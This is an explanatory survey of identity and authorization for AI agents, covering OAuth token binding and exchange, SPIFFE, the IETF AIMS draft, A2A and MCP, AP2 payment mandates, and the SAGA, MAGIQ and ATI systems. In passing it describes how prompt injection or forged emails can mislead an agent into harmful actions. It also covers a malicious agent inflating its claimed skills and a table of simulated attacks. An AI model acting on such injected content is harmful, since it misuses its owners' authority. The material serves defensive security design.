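OAuth's original access tokens were bearer tokens. Two later extensions add proof of possession. One, from 2020, ties a token to the certificate that the agent uses for mutual TLS. The other, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, 2023), works without certificates:

1. The agent generates a key pair and shows the authorization server that it controls the secret key. The server puts a hash of the public key into the access token.
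2. For each order, the agent signs a short statement with the type of request, the address of the booking service, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
3. The booking service checks the signature, compares the key with the hash in the token, and rejects statements that are old or that it has seen before.

A thief who finds the token in a log file cannot produce the signed statement. However, the statement does not cover the content of the order, so an attacker who controls a server that decrypts and forwards messages between the two firms could change the delivery address without invalidating the statement. Another standard, HTTP Message Signatures, can prevent this because the sender can also sign a hash of the content. Neither method helps if the attacker controls the computer that holds the key.

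Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency completed guidance in September 2026 on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens in federal cloud systems.

### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

A service that receives an order usually has to call other services to carry it out. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) advises against forwarding the token that came with the order, because this gives attackers more chances to steal it and use it elsewhere. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, and it describes how to apply existing standards to agents.

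*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020) provides an alternative. The service sends the token to an authorization server, authenticates itself and asks for a new token for the next service. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the original user, so the next service cannot tell that anyone else is involved. In delegation, the new token also has an "act" (actor) field that identifies the party acting for the user.

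Transaction tokens, another IETF draft, apply the same idea within one firm. The courier's booking service may consist of separate programs for prices, schedules and bills. If these programs pass the shop's access token among themselves, a thief could find it in a crash report and use it to place a different, more expensive order. The booking service therefore exchanges the access token for a transaction token that contains a unique transaction number and the details of this order, such as the price of $80. The billing program accepts the transaction token for this order only, and nobody can use it as an access token. It also typically expires quickly, which leaves a thief little time to misuse it.

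### Identities for running programs

In all these procedures the agent has to authenticate itself, so it needs a credential of its own. An operator could store a password in the agent's configuration file, but then the file needs protection, and so does whatever unlocks the file. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, avoids stored secrets by giving each program an identity when it starts. A SPIFFE identifier consists of a trust domain, such as courier.example, and a path, such as /dispatch. SPIRE, a widely used implementation, issues the credentials as follows:

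1. The operator writes a rule that describes the program, for example the user account it runs under and the software image it comes from.
2. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on. It can use a document signed by the cloud provider or a key in a security chip.
3. The dispatch agent starts and asks the helper for its identity, without presenting any secret. The helper asks the operating system which program is calling and compares the answer with the rules.
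4. If a rule matches, the dispatch agent receives a certificate with its identifier, and a matching secret key. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper renews it automatically.

The dispatch agent can then open a mutual TLS connection to, say, the courier's fleet server. Each side sends its certificate and signs the connection's opening messages, so an attacker can't reuse a recording of an earlier connection. Each also checks that an authority it trusts issued the other's certificate. If the two sides belong to different firms, each firm must first accept the other's authority, a step called federation. The shop can then be confident that the courier vouches for this program as its dispatch agent, but it still has to decide how much to trust the courier.

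A workload identity describes a program and the machine it runs on. If a supplier's email misleads the language model inside the program, the program has not changed, so it keeps its certificate and can renew it.

### The Agent Identity Management System

Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta, treat an agent as an ordinary workload that repeatedly queries a language model. They use the name Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) for the set of functions that control the agent's access. One product or several together can provide these functions.

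The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues in 2026, and a working-group document had replaced it by 9 September. Adoption commits the group to working on the text but does not make it a standard. The July 2026 version, the last before adoption, arranges AIMS in eight layers.

The lowest layer is the identifier, which may be a SPIFFE ID. Every agent must have exactly one, and it must stay the same while the identity exists because access decisions and logs refer to it.

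The second layer is the credential, which ties the identifier to a key and must have an expiry date. The draft calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agents. An API key is a long string that a service issues to a customer, whose software sends it with every request. Static keys work for any holder, do not show who is using them, usually last a long time and are awkward to replace. The draft does not reject every credential that works for any holder, since one of the SPIFFE formats it lists is a short-lived bearer token.

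Provisioning, the third layer, covers how agents obtain and renew credentials while they run. Before issuing a credential, the system checks the state of the agent and its environment. A risky deployment may require several independent kinds of evidence, such as attestation from a trusted execution environment. An agent that fails the check at renewal loses access when its current credential expires, so the operator often does not need to revoke access separately.

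This layer also contains the strictest rule about language models, that a model must never have access to the agent's credentials or to those for its tools. The surrounding software keeps the keys and adds the proof to a request after the model has chosen an action. A prompt injection then cannot make the model reveal a key, because the key is never in its input. It can still make the model choose a harmful action, which the software will carry out with a valid key, making the agent a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

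The fourth layer is authentication. Mutual TLS covers only a direct connection. For requests that pass through other servers, the draft offers signed HTTP messages or a *workload proof token*, a signed statement containing the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the agent's identity credential. Neither is tied to a particular connection, so the recipient has to guard against replays.

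Authorization, the fifth layer, relies on OAuth. An agent acting for a person uses the procedure in the booking example, and one acting for itself authenticates with its own credential and requests a token directly. If the shop and the courier each run an authorization server, the agent exchanges its token at the shop's server for a signed grant, then presents the grant to the courier's server to get an access token. The courier must already have agreed to accept grants from the shop's server.

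The draft also covers human approval. If the agent displays a question such as "Spend $90?" and the owner clicks yes, that click alone does not authorize the purchase. The authorization server has to obtain or record the approval, for example by sending a request to the owner's phone. Otherwise the courier would have only the agent's claim that the owner agreed. Kasselman and colleagues note that the protocol they suggest for this does not suit agents that need approval mid-task.

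The draft does not cover how an agent's *mission* is translated into a list of permissions, the step that differs most from ordinary software. The mission is usually in plain language, such as "get the fish here by four", and something has to translate it before the agent can request permissions. If the language model does this and someone has misled it, the agent can ask for the wrong permissions even though the request procedure is secure. The authorization server may refuse them, but only if its policy is strict enough.

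The sixth layer is monitoring. Services can subscribe to notices that a permission has changed or that a token may have leaked, and must then stop using old tokens and stored decisions without undue delay. If the shop's owner lowered the agent's spending limit at noon, such a notice would let the courier reject an order above the new limit at six, provided that the two firms had connected their systems. Logs must be tamper-evident and show, at a minimum:

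- which agent acted, and for whom
- what it tried to do, with which resource, and whether it received permission
- the time and a number that links related events
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and the reason

The remaining layers are policy and compliance. Policy is the complete set of rules and settings for the layers below. Operators should keep it in a form they can review and compare over time. Compliance means checking the logs against that policy. Kasselman and colleagues leave the content of both to each organisation, so two firms could follow AIMS fully and still allow their agents to do very different things.

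### From agent A to B to C

The shop's owner lets the purchasing agent, A, view the shop's stock at the cold store and release crates. A hires the courier's dispatch agent, B, which sends the robot, C, to fetch crate 17. For simplicity, suppose all three can use the cold store's authorization server. B exchanges a token from A for one of its own, and C does the same with a token from B. Under the 2020 standard, each new "act" field can contain the previous one, so the two exchanges produce the following records.

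| | Token used by A | Token used by B | Token used by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| On whose authority | Shop's owner | Shop's owner | Shop's owner |
| Current actor | A | B | C |
| Earlier actors | none | A | B, and before it A |
| Rights | View stock, release any crate | Release crate 17 | Release crate 17 at dock 2 |
| Valid until | 18:00 | 15:00 | 14:10 |
| With a single-step record | Owner, A | Owner, B | Owner, C |

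Each agent should pass on only what the next one needs. If R(X) is the set of rights in X's token, then

R(C) ⊆ R(B) ⊆ R(A)

and no token should outlast the one it came from. The standard allows a server to narrow rights in this way but does not require it, so the result depends on the server's policy.

The bottom row shows what a single-step record contains. Suppose the robot takes the crate to the wrong address. The cold store can see that C collected it on the owner's authority, but not that C's authority came through B and A. If an attacker had taken over B, the cold store also could not find and cancel the other tokens that had passed through B. Investigators would have to match the logs of three firms, none of which can demand the others' logs. Kasselman and colleagues specify fields for the current agent and its user but none for earlier agents in a chain. They ask operators to make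 it possible to reconstruct the whole chain from logs.

A nested record has its own limits. The 2020 standard treats earlier actors as information only, and a service may not base an access decision on them. Authorization servers write the record and the agents do not sign their own entries, so it is only as reliable as the servers. It also omits what the agents told each other. If B asked C for crate 17 because a forged email had changed the number, the record would look normal. The nested field also shows neither the firm's grant nor the robot's acceptance, both of which Lampson and colleagues' 1992 logic required before the robot could act for the firm.

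WorkOS, which sells login and access software, describes single-step delegation as manageable but tells readers to "expect to pioneer" with longer chains. The company also reports that NIST considers chains an open question. In its February 2026 concept paper, NIST asks in general terms how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf, but does not mention chains.

A firm could try to avoid the problem by forbidding its agents to delegate. Karp (2026) opposes this in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*. He has for decades promoted capabilities, the references that Hardy preferred to file names. A ban is hard to enforce. Proof of possession stops agent B from using agent A's token directly, but A can still forward B's requests as its own, and the log then doesn't show that B was involved.

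*Macaroons*, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues at Google presented in 2014, let agents narrow their rights without asking a server at each step. They use message authentication codes, the keyed checksums that also made Castro and Liskov's protocol fast. The cold store has a secret key k and gives A a token with the checksum s₀. Each agent then adds a condition before it passes the token on:

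s₀ = MAC(k, token number)

s₁ = MAC(s₀, "crate 17 only")

s₂ = MAC(s₁, "dock 2, before 14:10")

C receives the token number, the two conditions and s₂. It can add conditions but cannot remove one, because that would require s₀ or s₁, which it cannot calculate from s₂. The cold store recalculates the checksums from k and checks that the request meets the conditions. Each holder can therefore only narrow the token's rights, whereas token exchange relies on policy to ensure this. However, the basic form of the token does not show who added each condition, and it is a bearer token.

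The IETF held an exploratory session on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). Such sessions help the IETF decide whether a subject needs its own working group.

### NIST's questions and design tenets

The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a demonstration project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. The paper lists OAuth, SPIFFE and several other standards as candidates. One of the others creates and removes accounts automatically across systems, and another, Next Generation Access Control, represents users, resources and rules as a graph that can change in response to events. The possible test cases are agents for office work, security analysis and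 software development. Since the project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, its first results will be of little help in deciding how a courier should treat a purchasing agent it has never dealt with.

Booth and colleagues also ask the public whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, how to give an agent as few rights as possible when nobody can fully predict what it will need, and what happens when an agent combines data from several sources. For instance, an employee might be allowed to see a shop's delivery times and its staff rota separately, but an agent that combines them could reveal when the building is empty. Ordinary access control would not prevent this because it checks each source by itself.

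NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session on how the responses had shaped the planned project. In October, NIST published a set of design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), as the second post in a series on agent identity, authentication and authorization. The post's title uses the same term as the IETF draft.

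### Existing standards or new protocols

Kasselman and colleagues argue that many agent projects reinvent existing mechanisms that their designers overlooked, and that the results may not work together. They would rather combine established standards and add new ones only where gaps remain.

The history of OAuth partly supports them. In 2016, four years after the standard was published, Fett, Küsters and Schmitz published a formal analysis that found four attacks on it. In one, a program that used several authorization servers could fail to record which server had sent a code, and pass the code to a dishonest one. The IETF's 2022 fix adds the server's identity to the reply. Lowe repaired the Needham-Schroeder protocol the same way in 1995, by adding a missing name. A new protocol for agents may well contain similar undiscovered errors. But a combination of existing standards also needs analysis,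 because the code in this attack was genuine and the program still sent it to the wrong server.

Supporters of new protocols can point out that OAuth was developed around a person at a browser and an application that the service already knew. An agent may find a new supplier while its owner is asleep. It may also start *subagents*, temporary agents that do part of its task. Flanagan reports that a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups in San Francisco discussed whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy. The difference mattered less when all the copies did the same thing. But two copies of a purchasing agent can have different owners, tasks and inputs, so a service that blocks one for misbehaving may not want to block the other.

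Two separate proposals, both called AAuth, respond to these limits. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's version, from 2025, extends OAuth to agents that people reach by telephone or text message, where the browser procedure is not available. The agent asks for identifying details in conversation and uses them to request a token with limited rights. A main concern in the design is that a language model might invent such details and so gain access to a stranger's account. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, proposed the other AAuth as a separate protocol. In his design, each agent has its own identity and key, signs its requests, and does not have to register with a service beforehand.

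Existing standards already help with several of these cases. An agent can publish a description of itself at a web address and use the address as its OAuth identifier, so a service can look it up without prior registration. A server can ask an absent owner for approval by phone. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) builds on AIMS to cover platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform signs grants with a separate issuer for each customer account, and the receiving service needs to establish trust with that issuer only once. If the purchasing agent is a rented service that buys for thirty shops, the courier could tell from the issuer which shop is ordering. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) also builds on existing workload standards to give agents independent identities.

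South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, takes a position between the two, pointing to resources already available while treating access control for highly autonomous agents as a long-term question. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium than one might expect. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is working only on how automated visitors to websites can prove who they are.

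The argument for combining existing standards seems strong for agents inside one firm, because an administrator can provide the registration and trust that those standards require. New protocols can make the first contact easier between agents and services with no prior relationship. A service that receives a signed request from an unknown agent can recognise the same key next time, but it still needs someone to vouch for the agent or a reason to take the risk.

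### What an agent's identity reveals about its user

Flanagan points out that services have different reasons to identify agents, including settling who is liable, keeping out malicious requests and offering agents a more efficient service. These purposes require different information, and some require no identity at all. For example, the cold store has to check that the robot may collect crate 17, but it can do this without the name of the person who gave permission.

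An agent's requests can reveal more than ordinary browsing does. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. These instructions contain the person's medical condition, budget and secret job interview, while a visit to an airline's website would show only an interest in flying.

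Flanagan is particularly concerned that services could use identifiers to link a person's activities in different parts of life. AIMS makes this easier in one respect, because it requires each agent to have a single identifier that does not change. If a personal agent works for only one user, its identifier is almost as revealing as the user's name. A pharmacy, an employer and a landlord that compared their logs could see that they had all dealt with the same agent. Carleton's identifiers are opaque, meaning they contain no readable information, but each one only ever belongs to one agent, so services could still use it to link records.

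Kasselman and colleagues include privacy rules in their draft. Tokens should contain as little personal information as possible and work for only one recipient, and agents should request only the rights they need. Services should log a token's number or hash instead of the whole token. Where a token would otherwise reveal too much, the draft recommends introspection. The token can then be a meaningless string that the service looks up with the authorization server. However, this also reduces privacy, because it shows the authorization server when and where the agent uses the token.

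OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, can give each service a different identifier for the same user. Services can still link their records of that user if the user's agent gives them all the same permanent identifier. Changing the agent's certificates, as in the vehicle system, would make this harder, but that system needed a vast supply of certificates and relied on organisations that every car maker accepted. The courier would also find it harder to deal with a purchasing agent that changed its name every five minutes, because the agent could not build up a payment history under any one name.

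## Protocols for agents with different owners, 2024 to 2026

The cold store can check the robot's token because it already knows the server that issued it. When a purchasing agent first contacts a courier, the two may have no such server in common, so each agent needs another way to show who is responsible for it. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers proposed identifiers and credentials for this, and companies published protocols that let agents with different owners work together.

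### Identifiers and shared infrastructure

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed an identifier for each *instance* of an AI system, meaning one running copy with its own user, history and tools. Developers already publish system cards that describe a model, but a system card covers every copy of that model.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, treated such identifiers as part of *agent infrastructure*, the technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that influence what agents do. They compared it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without retraining drivers. Some of this infrastructure would link an agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. An intermediary could keep the owner's name private and release it only when somebody has a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

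Other parts would certify claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use. Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers can be careless, and give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Attackers can also steal identifiers or use them to pick out valuable targets.

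An identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a tool that undoes an agent's mistakes helps even its first user. Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm as less mature.

### Permission signed by the owner

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a way for a person to give an agent limited authority that other parties can verify. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect:

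1. The shop's owner logs in to an OpenID provider, which issues an ID token about the owner.
2. The owner registers the purchasing agent with the provider. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limitations.
3. The owner signs a *delegation token*, which contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes. It also states what the agent may do and when the permission expires.

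With ordinary OAuth, the courier's own server issues the token, so the courier's only evidence that the owner agreed is its own record. A delegation token has the owner's signature, which either firm could show to a court.

The AIMS draft leaves open how to turn an instruction such as "get the fish here by four" into precise permissions. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the instruction into formal rules, which the owner reviews and conventional software enforces. They recommend rules about resources, such as accounts and files, because these are easier to list than every task an agent might perform. The owner needs to review the rules because the model may translate incorrectly, but people asked to approve too many requests tend to stop reading them. South and colleagues left testing the translation step to future work.

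### Tools and other agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives AI applications a standard way to use tools and data. The purchasing agent's software runs an MCP client, which connects to servers that offer tools, such as a search of the cold store's stock. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that authorization relationships in such a system can span several organisations.

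MCP's November 2025 revision made authorization optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025). Servers that support it over the web should follow the protocol's OAuth-based rules, but programs that communicate locally through standard input and output should not. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the July 2026 revision, which tightened authorization and removed the need for servers to remember earlier requests. The second change mainly makes large services easier to run, because any copy of a server can now handle any request.

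In MCP, an agent uses whatever it connects to as a tool. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, lets an agent connect to another agent. The Linux Foundation has hosted A2A since June 2025, according to Tyk's *A2A protocol*, and specification.website's *A2A agent cards* dates version 1.0 to March 2026. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the participants as independent and potentially opaque, so the shop can deal with the dispatch agent without access to its model, tools or memory.

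An order under version 1.0 could go as follows:

1. *Discovery.* The purchasing agent downloads the courier's *agent card* from a standard location on the courier's website.
2. *Card.* The card describes the dispatch agent and lists its skills, such as refrigerated delivery, and the interfaces through which other agents can reach it.
3. *Signature.* If the courier has signed the card, the purchasing agent first puts the card's fields and spacing into a standard form, so that the same content always gives the same hash. It then fetches the key that the signature refers to and verifies the signature.
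4. *Connection.* The purchasing agent chooses the first listed interface that it supports, and stops if there is none. It must state the protocol version in every request, or the dispatch agent will assume version 0.3.
5. *Authentication.* The card can say which credentials the courier requires, for example an OAuth token. The purchasing agent obtains one outside A2A and sends it alongside the message, not in it.
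6. *Task.* The purchasing agent sends its order. The dispatch agent can reply immediately or open a task with an identifier and a status, which later changes to "completed" or "failed", for example.

specification.website lists the card's required fields, which include a name, a description, a version, skills and interfaces. The fields for signatures and authentication methods are optional. A courier could therefore publish a valid card that has no signature and asks for no credentials.

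An unsigned card may be enough if the purchasing agent downloads it from the courier's website over TLS, because the connection shows which website it came from. A signature is more useful if the card comes from a directory or another agent. However, the signature can include the address of the key needed to check it, so a forger could give the address of their own key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that each operator must decide which signers to accept and what to do when a key is revoked. It adds that a valid signature does not prove that an agent is safe or reliable.

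The purchasing agent also has to choose a courier. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this to using a search engine, because the agent has to rank abilities that other parties claim to have. An agent can exaggerate the skills listed in its card without faking its identity. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security firm Trustwave SpiderLabs, which found that a malicious agent could attract most of the tasks this way.

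### Decentralised identifiers and credentials

AgentDID addresses both identity and such claims, using two standards from the World Wide Web Consortium. One defines the *decentralised identifier* (DID), a name that its owner creates without a registry's permission. A DID leads to a document that lists its public keys. In AgentDID, a *controller*, here the courier, creates the dispatch agent's keys and records the agent's DID on a blockchain, where anyone can look it up.

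A *verifiable credential* is a signed statement by an issuer about the holder of an identifier. For example, a food safety inspector could certify that the courier's agent may book refrigerated transport. The purchasing agent checks the credential in three steps:

1. It sends the dispatch agent a new random number.
2. The dispatch agent signs the number together with its credential. As in the Needham-Schroeder protocol, the number prevents anyone from replaying an old reply.
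3. The purchasing agent checks the dispatch agent's signature against the key in the DID document, and the inspector's signature against the inspector's key.

Because a credential may be out of date, Xu and colleagues add a challenge about the agent's current state, such as its workload or the context it is working with. They tested AgentDID on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain, where operations took seconds and cost less than a dollar.

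The design removes the need for a central registry of names, but it relies on controllers and issuers to do their jobs correctly, even though this authentication is called "trustless" in the paper's subtitle. The shop still needs a reason to believe the inspector, and a dishonest firm can create as many identifiers as it likes.

### Payment mandates

Payment systems are usually designed for a person to approve each purchase. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the login-standards group FIDO Alliance, argues that agents also need verifiable evidence of what their users have authorized. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this through *mandates*, signed records of what an agent may buy.

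AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate for the seller and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money. If the shop's owner is not available to approve the final order, the purchase works like this:

1. *Limits.* The owner reviews the agent's limits on a *trusted surface*, a screen that must not depend on a language model. The owner then signs "open" mandates for, say, one refrigerated delivery for at most $100. These contain the agent's public key.
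2. *Offer.* The courier signs a checkout for a delivery that costs $80.
3. *Order.* The purchasing agent signs "closed" mandates for this delivery with its own key. They contain the hash of the courier's checkout.
4. *Payment approval.* The credential provider, which could be the shop's bank, checks the payment mandate against the owner's limits. It then releases a payment credential.
5. *Sale.* The courier checks that the checkout mandate matches its offer and the owner's limits. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for this order.
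6. *Receipts.* The courier and the payment processor return signed receipts.

The shop's bank can now enforce the $100 limit, so the shop no longer has to rely on the courier to do so. AP2 requires deterministic software to do the checking, even where a language model handles other communication. A supplier's misleading email could still persuade the purchasing agent to accept a bad offer for $100, but not to exceed the limit.

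Some of AP2's protections depend on how firms use it. An agent must not use the same open mandates for several purchases, but a misled agent might ignore this rule, so the bank would have to track which mandates it has already accepted. AP2 also lets verifiers accept mandates from a list of approved agent providers instead of checking the user's signature. The bank then relies only on the provider's assurance that the user agreed.

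AP2 does not yet specify how one shopping agent can pass a mandate to another. More broadly, *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no widely deployed token format carried a verifiable delegation chain.

| Evidence in the delivery | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card | The courier published this description of its agent | Whether the description is true |
| Delegation token | The owner gave the agent this authority | Whether the agent uses it sensibly |
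| Verifiable credential | The inspector certified the courier's agent | Whether the robot's cooler works today |
| Payment mandate | The payment is within the limits that the owner or agent provider signed | Whether the shop needed the delivery |
| Payment receipt | The processor accepted or rejected the payment | Whether the fish arrived cold |

### SAGA, MAGIQ and Agent Trust Infrastructure

Researchers have also built complete systems that control which agents may interact and what they may do. SAGA, for example, has a central service, the Provider, that keeps a register of users and their agents. Each user decides how many requests other agents may send to the user's agent. The receiving agent then issues a token to an agent it accepts.

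*MAGIQ* (Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to SAGA with stricter limits and signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Two of its five authors also worked on SAGA. A certificate authority certifies the shop's owner, and the owner signs the purchasing agent's key. Before the agent contacts the courier, the Provider checks that both owners allow the contact and that the agent has not used up its permitted number of sessions.

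MAGIQ also limits the number of messages in a session, using an idea that Rivest and Shamir proposed for small electronic payments in 1996. Suppose the owner allows three messages. The agent starts with a secret value s₀ and computes

s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁), s₃ = H(s₂)

The owner's software signs s₃ and the number 3. The agent includes s₂ in its first message, and the courier checks that its hash is s₃. The second message contains s₁ and the third s₀. The agent cannot send a valid fourth message, because it would need a value whose hash is s₀, which nobody can find in practice. The full version also includes the session and the other agent's name in each hash, so the agent cannot reuse the values elsewhere.

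Avizeh and colleagues proved that MAGIQ keeps messages confidential and enforces the owners' limits, even when other protocols run at the same time. The proof assumes that attackers take over agents before the protocol starts, not while it is running. The message limit holds if at least one of the two agents is honest. The limit restricts how much an agent can send but not what it says, so an agent could still agree to a bad price in a single message.

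MAGIQ is also meant to let anyone trace a message to its sender, but it seems doubtful that this can establish the exact wording of later messages in a session. Those messages carry a checksum based on a secret key that both agents have, so the courier's agent could alter an order it received and compute a matching checksum. The revealed hash value would show that the shop's agent had sent a message, but apparently not its wording.

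*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* has no central Provider (Nguyen and Husain, 2026). It lets each organisation run its own certificate authority and exchange public keys with its partners. The shop accepts a certificate from the courier's authority only for the courier's own agents.

ATI also addresses changes that don't affect an agent's key, such as a different model or altered instructions. The courier's authority can record the approved model and tools and a hash of the instructions in the agent's identity token. Each request then includes a signed report of what is running, and the shop compares this with the token. But the report comes from the computer that runs the agent, so a courier that controls this computer could falsify the report.

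Nguyen and Husain tried 14 attacks on agents in a simulation, using five language models. The share of attack attempts that failed rose from 43% without ATI to 84% with it. Legitimate tasks succeeded about as often with ATI (92%) as without it (91%).

| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Using an expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
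| Telling another organisation's agent to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% |
| Combining private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the choice of attacks, because ATI stopped almost every attempt that one of its entry checks directly addressed but made little difference to prompt injection. When agents combine private data, ATI records it for later review, because a legitimate task can look exactly the same. The simulation ran in a single process, so it did not test whether the system works across different firms' computers.

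The three systems compare as follows.

| | SAGA | MAGIQ | ATI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues credentials | The receiving agent issues access tokens, with the Provider's help | An authority certifies users, who sign their agents' keys; the Provider authorizes sessions | Each organisation certifies its own agents |
| Who must be reliable | The central Provider | The certificate authority, the users and a Provider that follows the protocol | Each organisation's authority and the computers that run the agents |
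| Security evidence | Formal proofs of basic message security | Formal proofs of message security and limits | Attack tests in a simulation |
| Added time | 0.165 seconds per task | 0.176 seconds per task | About 174 microseconds per request |

Avizeh and colleagues calculated the times for SAGA and MAGIQ with two agents in Europe and Asia and a Provider in the western United States. The ATI figure covers only computation on one laptop, so it does not show that ATI would be faster between continents. All three systems add little delay compared with the time a language model needs. In tests with newer models, MAGIQ added between 0.6% and 2.4% to the model's own time.

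### Central, federated and decentralised designs

SAGA and MAGIQ are centralised because every agent depends on one Provider. ATI is federated because each organisation vouches for its own agents and decides which partners to accept. AgentDID is decentralised because agents' names do not depend on any organisation's register.

*Impersonation.* A hacked Provider in MAGIQ could not invent an agent for the shop on its own, because the courier also checks the owner's signature on the agent's key. A hacked certificate authority would be more dangerous, because it could certify a false owner. In ATI, an attacker who takes over the courier's authority can create false agents for the courier but not for the shop. With a DID, an attacker needs the secret key to take over an existing name, but anyone can create a convincing new name, so the shop has to rely on credentials from an issuer it knows.

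*Revocation.* A central Provider can stop introducing a compromised agent to others, but in MAGIQ agents contact the Provider only at the start of a session, so an existing session can continue until it reaches its limits. Shorter sessions reduce this delay and require little extra computation. If 100 agents each started a new session every minute, the Provider's checks would take about seven minutes of computing time a day. In ATI, each organisation keeps its own list of revoked agents and has to send changes to its partners, but Nguyen and Husain have not built a system for doing so. South and colleagues note that verifiable credentials also need more work on revocation, which OpenID Connect already supports well.

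*Privacy.* MAGIQ's Provider can see which agents want to contact each other, and Avizeh and colleagues did not analyse how much this reveals. A verifiable credential lets the holder disclose only the necessary facts, without contacting a central provider for every check. For example, the purchasing agent could show that its owner runs a registered food business without giving the owner's name. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposed similar selective disclosure for A2A agent cards, and a new draft has since replaced it. But if an agent always uses the same DID, a public blockchain can make its activities easy to connect. ATI's certificates and logs can also reveal which organisations work together.

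*Concentration of power.* The firm that runs a central Provider could exclude a courier from the market or charge it for access, and an outage would stop agents everywhere from starting new sessions. A federation avoids this but requires more agreements. If every organisation deals directly with every other, eight organisations need 28 exchanges of keys and 1,000 need 499,500. Large members may not bother to make an agreement with a small fish shop. Decentralised names avoid both problems, although a few issuers could become as powerful as a central Provider if everyone demands their credentials.

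Xu and colleagues argue that central services would also be too slow for very large numbers of agents. Measurements so far give this little support, because MAGIQ's Provider needed only about 3 milliseconds to authorize a session. Privacy and independence are better reasons to decentralize.

A federated design seems to suit the shop and a courier it uses every week, since the two firms can exchange keys when they sign their contract. For a first order with an unknown courier, a Provider or credential issuer that both sides accept has to introduce them. South and colleagues expect combined designs, such as a verifiable credential inside an ordinary OpenID token, to be the most practical.

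### Signatures that may need replacing

All these designs fail if an attacker can forge signatures, because a false certificate, agent card or payment mandate would pass the same checks as a genuine one. A powerful enough quantum computer could forge RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two most widely used types. SAGA and ATI both use elliptic-curve keys, and AP2 gives an elliptic-curve scheme as its example. Avizeh and colleagues cite a draft plan in which NIST would discourage both types from 2030 and disallow them after 2035.

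MAGIQ replaces them with two kinds of post-quantum signature. It uses ML-DSA, a standard that NIST published in August 2024, for the connections between agents. It uses XMSS, whose security depends only on hash functions, for the long-term identities of users and agents. These signatures add little delay, but setting up a session takes 88.65 KB of data, about 42 times the 2.12 KB in SAGA. Each user and each agent must also register once, which takes about 36 seconds of computation.

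XMSS has another drawback for software that people often copy. An XMSS private key contains many one-time keys, so the signer has to keep track of which ones it has used. If an operator restores an agent from an old backup, the agent could reuse a key, which might let an attacker forge its signature.

Advances in mathematics can also threaten signatures. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so operators cannot tell from the statement whether the signatures in their agent systems are at risk. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect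 the newer US post-quantum standards. Both plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

This is reassuring about the ML-DSA signatures in MAGIQ. XMSS is not among the August 2024 standards, but one of those standards also builds signatures from hash functions, so a weakness that broke hash-based signatures in general would probably have affected that standard too.

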